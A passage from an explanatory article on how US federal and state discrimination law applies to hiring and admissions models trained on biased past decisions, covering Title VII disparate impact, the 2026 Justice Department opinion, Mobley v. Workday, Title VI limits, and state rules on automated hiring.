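The employer has an argument even on the Office of Legal Counsel's view. The office accepts that the Supreme Court has allowed race-based action to remedy specific instances of past discrimination, and the emails document specific instances of sex discrimination. But the cleaned model would help future applicants rather than the women the former manager rejected, and it would disadvantage men who had nothing to do with him. An employer could remedy the earlier discrimination more directly by contacting the rejected women, as St George's did when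 it offered places to three rejected applicants.

Dropping the former manager's records is probably the safest correction. It removes men's and women's records alike, and with random assignment it leaves the same hiring rates as the targeted weights. The employer loses half its data, which could matter if it has few records of some kinds of applicant. A court that cared about purpose could still ask why the employer dropped the records. The employer would have a good answer if it would also have dropped the records of a manager who took bribes, but not if it tried removing several managers' records and kept the version that selected the most women.

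Equalising all the hiring rates is the hardest option to defend. The emails explain why one manager hired fewer women than his colleague did, but not the colleague's own gap between 30% and 20%. To justify the rest of the correction, the employer would have only a statistical disparity, which was not enough in *Ricci*.

### University admissions

A university would have less room to make such corrections by race. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court held that race-conscious admissions at two universities were unconstitutional. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act holds private universities that take federal money to the same limits on racial classification that the Constitution places on governments. The ruling applied to higher education, though lawyers expected it to make employers more cautious as well (HR Dive, 2026).

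Title VI has no equivalent of section 2000e-2(k), so a university can't easily use the justification that *Ricci* left open to employers, that they would otherwise have been liable for disparate impact. The Office of Legal Counsel reads the Harvard decision as still allowing race-based action to remedy specific, identified instances of unlawful discrimination, but a gap in admission rates would not show that such discrimination had occurred.

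A university with unusually good records might not need to compare groups. If an American university found that an old scoring program explicitly penalized non-European names, as the one at St George's did, it could recalculate every past score without the penalty and train a new model on the results. This would change the scores of people with non-European names, and no court appears to have ruled on that either. But the university would be undoing a known penalty instead of aiming for a particular racial balance, so a rejected applicant would have difficulty calling the change a racial preference.

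## Who can bring a disparate-impact claim now

A woman rejected by an employer's model in December 2026 can still sue under Title VII over an unintended disparity. Congress has not changed section 2000e-2(k), and the Supreme Court has not struck it down. But federal agencies have largely stopped investigating such complaints, so she would have to find a lawyer and most of the evidence herself. State law may give her a second claim. A rejected university applicant has far fewer legal options.

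### Federal agencies withdraw

On April 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. It directed agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority and review those already under way. In the order, Trump objected to a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes. Under Title VII, however, showing a difference in outcomes is only the first of three steps, and the employer can still justify its practice.

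An executive order can't repeal a statute, but a president has a lot of control over which cases agencies pursue. In September 2025, the EEOC gave its staff until the end of the month to close pending complaints that relied only on disparate impact.

An applicant still has to file a complaint with the EEOC before suing under Title VII. Once the agency issues a notice, she has 90 days to sue. She mainly loses the agency's investigation. The EEOC can demand an employer's records before anyone sues, while an applicant may not know that software scored her. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) cites experts who give this as one reason there are so few lawsuits over such tools.

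Money is another obstacle. Title VII allows compensatory and punitive damages only for intentional discrimination. Someone who wins a disparate-impact case can receive back pay, legal fees and a court order changing the practice, which may not be enough to interest a lawyer in a single rejected application. Large group lawsuits are therefore more practical than individual ones.

### The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026

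On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, told the EEOC's chair that the agency's approach to disparate impact was unconstitutional.

The office argues that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment, not equal results, and that the government may not discriminate by race or pressure anyone else to do so. It reasons that nearly every job requirement disadvantages some group more than others, so an employer who could be liable for unequal results alone has a reason to track those results and make decisions by race to even them out. The office cites *Ricci*, in which New Haven discarded exam results, as an example. It concludes that disparate-impact liability is constitutional only as a way to detect practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination.

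Much of the support for the office's reading of Title VII comes from Supreme Court decisions on other statutes. In 2015, the Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act but warned that liability based solely on a statistical disparity would raise serious constitutional questions. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), it held that a section of the Voting Rights Act imposes liability only if the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The office reads Title VII the same way, on the principle of preferring a reasonable reading of a statute that avoids a constitutional problem.

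It sets three limits on disparate-impact claims:

- The employer need only show that its practice is a rational, convenient or helpful way to serve a valid business purpose. The office presumes that aptitude tests, background checks, SAT scores and high-school graduation requirements are job-related.
- The plaintiff must prove that the practice itself caused the disparity, and not outside factors or the employer's other practices. She must allege facts that support this when she files the lawsuit.
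- The plaintiff must also prove that an alternative would reduce the disparity and serve the employer equally well, including on cost. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, that is not enough.

Under these limits, an employer whose model copied prejudiced recruiters would have a good chance of winning even in history A, where half of the qualified women had wrong labels. Imitating experienced recruiters sounds like a rational way to choose workers. The employer could blame the disparity on its old recruiters, although the plaintiff could reply that the model, not the recruiters, rejected this year's applicants. A fairer model would also look less accurate on the employer's own records (84% against 90% in the earlier example), so its effectiveness would be debatable.

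Looking for likely intent also works poorly when a model inherits prejudice from its training data. The recruiters who marked women down may have left years ago, and the people running the model may not know that it reproduces the recruiters' bias.

### Objections to the opinion

The office's limits are hard to reconcile with the statute's text. Presuming that a practice is job-related shifts much of the burden of persuasion back to the plaintiff, as *Wards Cove* did before Congress overrode it. The office would also require every plaintiff to prove an alternative, although under the statute a plaintiff wins without one if the employer fails to justify its practice.

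*Griggs* is another difficulty, because the office now presumes that diplomas and aptitude tests are job-related, and those are the requirements Duke Power failed to justify. The office answers that Duke Power's conduct carried a serious risk of intentional discrimination. That is true, but the Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found that it did not intend to discriminate.

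The constitutional concern is still serious. The Court deliberately left it open in *Ricci*, and *Callais* suggests the current justices are willing to narrow a civil-rights statute for similar reasons. Any employer can make the office's arguments in its defence, and a judge may accept them.

By custom, federal agencies treat the office's opinions as binding, but courts and private plaintiffs do not have to follow them. The opinion does not address age claims, because the Constitution gives less protection against age discrimination than against race discrimination.

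The office's reading could still affect private lawsuits indirectly, because employers have a defence if they relied in good faith on the EEOC's written interpretations. If the EEOC formally adopted the reading, an employer that relied on it might escape liability even if a court later rejected it.

### The Uniform Guidelines and demographic data

The Office of Legal Counsel also argued that the Uniform Guidelines require more documentation than Title VII does. It counted 34 "essential" items that an employer must document in a study of criterion validity, 25 for construct validity and 19 for content validity. In July 2026, OPM, the federal government's personnel agency, removed references to the Guidelines from its own regulations. By October, the White House was reviewing rules from the Justice Department and the EEOC to rescind the Guidelines.

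The Guidelines stay in force until a rescission takes effect. DirectEmployers reports that on June 24, two weeks after the opinion, the White House's regulatory office approved the Guidelines' record-keeping requirements for another three years.

SIOP (2025), the professional society for psychologists who study work and design hiring tests, opposed rescinding the 1978 Guidelines. It warned that without them, managers could define merit however they liked. It also cited research suggesting that well-designed and validated selection procedures can raise productivity by 20 to 50%, though this supports validating tests, not necessarily keeping the Guidelines.

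Rescission would not overturn *Griggs* or *Albemarle*, and expert witnesses could still calculate impact ratios if they had the data. The more practical problem might be that they lack it, because the Guidelines tell employers to keep records on the race and sex of applicants. Suppose the employer in the running example kept such records only for the 300 men and 150 women it hired. Those records would be the same whether 1,000 men and 1,000 women had applied, for an impact ratio of 0.5, or 1,000 men and 500 women, for a ratio of 1.0.

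The EEOC also wants to end the EEO-1 and related reports, in which large employers count their workers by race and sex. The White House finished reviewing that proposal on June 9, according to Bloomberg Law's *EEOC Rescission of Data Collection Leaves White House Review* (2026). Ogletree Deakins, a law firm, notes that existing duties continue until the rulemaking is complete.

Seyfarth, another law firm, describes these reports as the federal government's most comprehensive source of demographic information on American workforces. They cover employees, not applicants, so they can't show selection rates. But they can show that a company employs far fewer women than similar companies do, which gives an investigator a reason to ask for its hiring records. Without the reports, researchers could still run correspondence experiments, but those are expensive, and deciding which employers to test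 would be harder.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

The most important test of private enforcement is a lawsuit against Workday, which says more than 11,500 organisations use its software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, filed it in February 2023. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's screening tools and been rejected every time. Some rejections allegedly came within hours, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (Columbus' BIN 1230, 2026). His résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college whose name could have served as a proxy for his race.

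Mobley first had to show that he could sue a software company that was not going to employ him. He argued that Workday was an employment agency, but the court rejected this in January 2024, according to Law and the Workplace (2024). He then argued that Workday was an agent of its customers. An employer's agent can count as an "employer" under Title VII and the federal laws on age and disability, according to the law firm Maynard Nexsen. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed this theory to proceed because Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated part of their hiring, including rejecting applicants, to Workday's tools. She did not accept his claim that Workday intended to discriminate.

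The theory does not cover software that merely applies criteria the employer chose. Lin compared a vendor of such software to the maker of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort applicants by age. Workday would not be liable as an agent if its software did only that.

On May 16, 2025, she allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 and over so they could join the age claim. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) required only "substantial allegations" that these people had faced a common policy of using Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen them. She did not decide whether the AI had put older applicants at a disadvantage. Workday said its customers had used the software to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period covered. More than 15,000 people have joined the claim.

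In January 2026, Workday also argued that the federal age-discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts had already reached that conclusion. Lin disagreed, and on July 6 she refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The two appeals courts' decisions still bind federal judges in their regions, which include Illinois and Florida, so an older applicant who brought the same claim there would probably lose.

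On June 22, 2026, Lin ruled that the plaintiffs could also sue under California law, even if they lived elsewhere and had applied for jobs in other states. According to Claims Journal, she reasoned that Workday had allegedly taken part in the unlawful conduct from its California headquarters. She allowed a claim to proceed that Workday's software screens out disabled people through proxies such as gaps in their employment history. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure to add it.

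In September, the plaintiffs asked the court to certify nationwide classes on race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked Lin to break up the age group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues in its filings that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the people who joined, that two different companies built the three disputed features, and that each customer decides whether to turn them on. The data from discovery, the required exchange of evidence between the two sides, do not include applicants' ages, so the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age. The expert also gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.

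The missing ages are a serious problem for a claim about age. Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation years could often substitute for them. A proxy for age would then help the people it usually harms.

Workday also makes a weaker argument, that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Most applications fail with or without the feature, so these outcomes don't show whether it affects older applicants' chances. Suppose employers without the feature interviewed 10% of younger applicants and 9% of older ones, while employers with it interviewed 10% and 6%. Nearly all applicants to both groups of employers would report rejection, yet the feature might be widening the gap. The plaintiffs would need selection rates by age to find out whether it is.

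No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate, and the company denies it. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

### What discovery would have to show about training data

Mobley's complaint alleges label bias without using the term. It says that one tool, the Workday Assessment Connector, can observe that an employer disfavours members of a protected group and then recommend them less often. It also says that the algorithms learn only from a company's existing employees. Workday disputes that it trains its AI on employers' workforces. It told the court that the Connector only links customers to other companies' AI, but it had not offered evidence for this when Lin ruled in 2025.

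The plaintiffs would have to establish what each tool learned from, because the tools may work differently. Candidate Skills Match compares the skills in a résumé with those in a job posting and reports a "strong", "good", "fair" or "low" match. If that is all it does, it may not have learned from past hiring decisions. It could still disadvantage a group through the skills that employers ask for, or by failing to recognise how some applicants describe their skills.

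A tool trained on recruiters' decisions about which applicants to move forward would be more likely to copy the recruiters' prejudice. A tool trained only on current employees would have no rejected applicants to compare them with, and it might favour people who resembled them. Discovery would also have to show whether a tool pooled many employers' records, which outcome it predicted and whether it kept learning from recruiters' choices after a customer turned it on.

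The plaintiffs do not need all of this to prove a disparity, since scores and selection rates could be enough, but they may need it to show who was responsible. Lin wrote that evidence common to all the plaintiffs could show how much of any disparity came from employers' preferences and how much from Workday's algorithms. If a tool learned from each employer's decisions, the two would be hard to separate, because the algorithm would work by inferring the employer's preferences. Workday could say that it was only carrying out its customers' wishes. The plaintiffs could answer that no customer had written those criteria down, and that a tool that infers them does more than a spreadsheet does.

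Even complete training records might not show that the recruiters had been wrong, so the plaintiffs might also need independent assessments of rejected applicants.

### Why a university applicant has a weaker claim

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, including nearly all American universities. Federal agencies had long issued regulations under it that also prohibited unintended disparities. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), a woman relied on one of these regulations to challenge Alabama's English-only driving tests. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that private individuals cannot sue to enforce such regulations, because Title VI itself prohibits only intentional discrimination.

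Agencies could still enforce the regulations themselves, for example by threatening to withhold money. In December 2025, the Justice Department repealed its own regulations, reasoning that Title VI gives agencies no power to prohibit unintended disparities. The Office of Legal Counsel repeats this reasoning. Other agencies had issued similar regulations, but *Sandoval* prevents applicants from suing under those too.

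Suppose an employer and a university each train a model on past decisions, and each model selects 30% of white applicants and 15% of Black applicants.

| | Job applicant | University applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Title VII | Title VI |
| Can an individual sue over an unintended disparity? | Yes | No |
| Use of the 15-point gap as evidence | Can establish the first step if the model caused it | Possible evidence of intent, but rarely enough alone |
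| Does the institution have to justify the model? | Yes, once the applicant proves the first step | Only if there is enough other evidence of intent |

Intent is also hard to prove. In a 1979 case on job preferences for veterans, the Supreme Court held that a decision-maker must have acted at least partly because of the effect on a group, and that knowing about the effect is not enough. A university that kept using its model after seeing the 15-point gap would therefore not necessarily have discriminated intentionally.

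Title VI does not cover sex discrimination. A different statute, Title IX, covers it but exempts undergraduate admissions at private colleges. Courts have generally applied the reasoning of *Sandoval* to Title IX too.

State law sometimes allows claims that federal law does not. The Illinois Civil Rights Act of 2003 allows people to sue state and local public bodies, including public universities, over policies that have a discriminatory effect.

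### State rules on automated hiring

States can prohibit unintended disparities in hiring even if federal agencies ignore them. In Executive Order 14281, the president told the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides such rules. Title VII expressly preserves state discrimination laws unless they require or permit something that Title VII forbids. A challenger would therefore probably have to argue that a state was pressuring employers to engage in disparate treatment.

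California's regulations on automated hiring took effect on October 1, 2025. They apply the state's existing discrimination law, which covers disparate impact, to software that makes or helps make employment decisions. Employers must keep the related data for four years. A court may consider whether an employer tested its software for bias, how good the tests were and how the employer responded to the results. The rules also cover agents that carry out an employer's functions, which makes it easier to sue companies like Workday.

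An Illinois law in force since January 1, 2026, forbids employers to use AI in hiring if it "has the effect" of discriminating against a protected group. This wording does not require intent, so an older applicant in Illinois who has no disparate-impact claim under federal age law may have one under state law. The law also forbids using ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected trait and requires employers to tell people when they use AI in hiring.

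New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules in December 2025 under its general discrimination law. They cover employment and other areas such as housing, and they apply to automated hiring tools. An employer there can be liable for an unintended disparity even if it bought the software from someone else.

Colorado's law is less settled. Its 2024 AI Act required developers and employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which it defined to include unlawful "differential treatment or impact", so it was clearly meant to cover unintended disparities. Only the state's attorney general could enforce it. The legislature postponed the act's start from February 1 to June 30, 2026, amid pressure to rewrite it, and the 2024 text may no longer be the current law.

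Connecticut and New York City have taken narrower steps. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, a Connecticut law has, since October 1, 2026, barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims. New York City requires a yearly independent audit of many automated hiring tools and makes employers publish the impact ratios, with penalties of up to $1,500 a day for each violation. But the city sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply with the audit rule.
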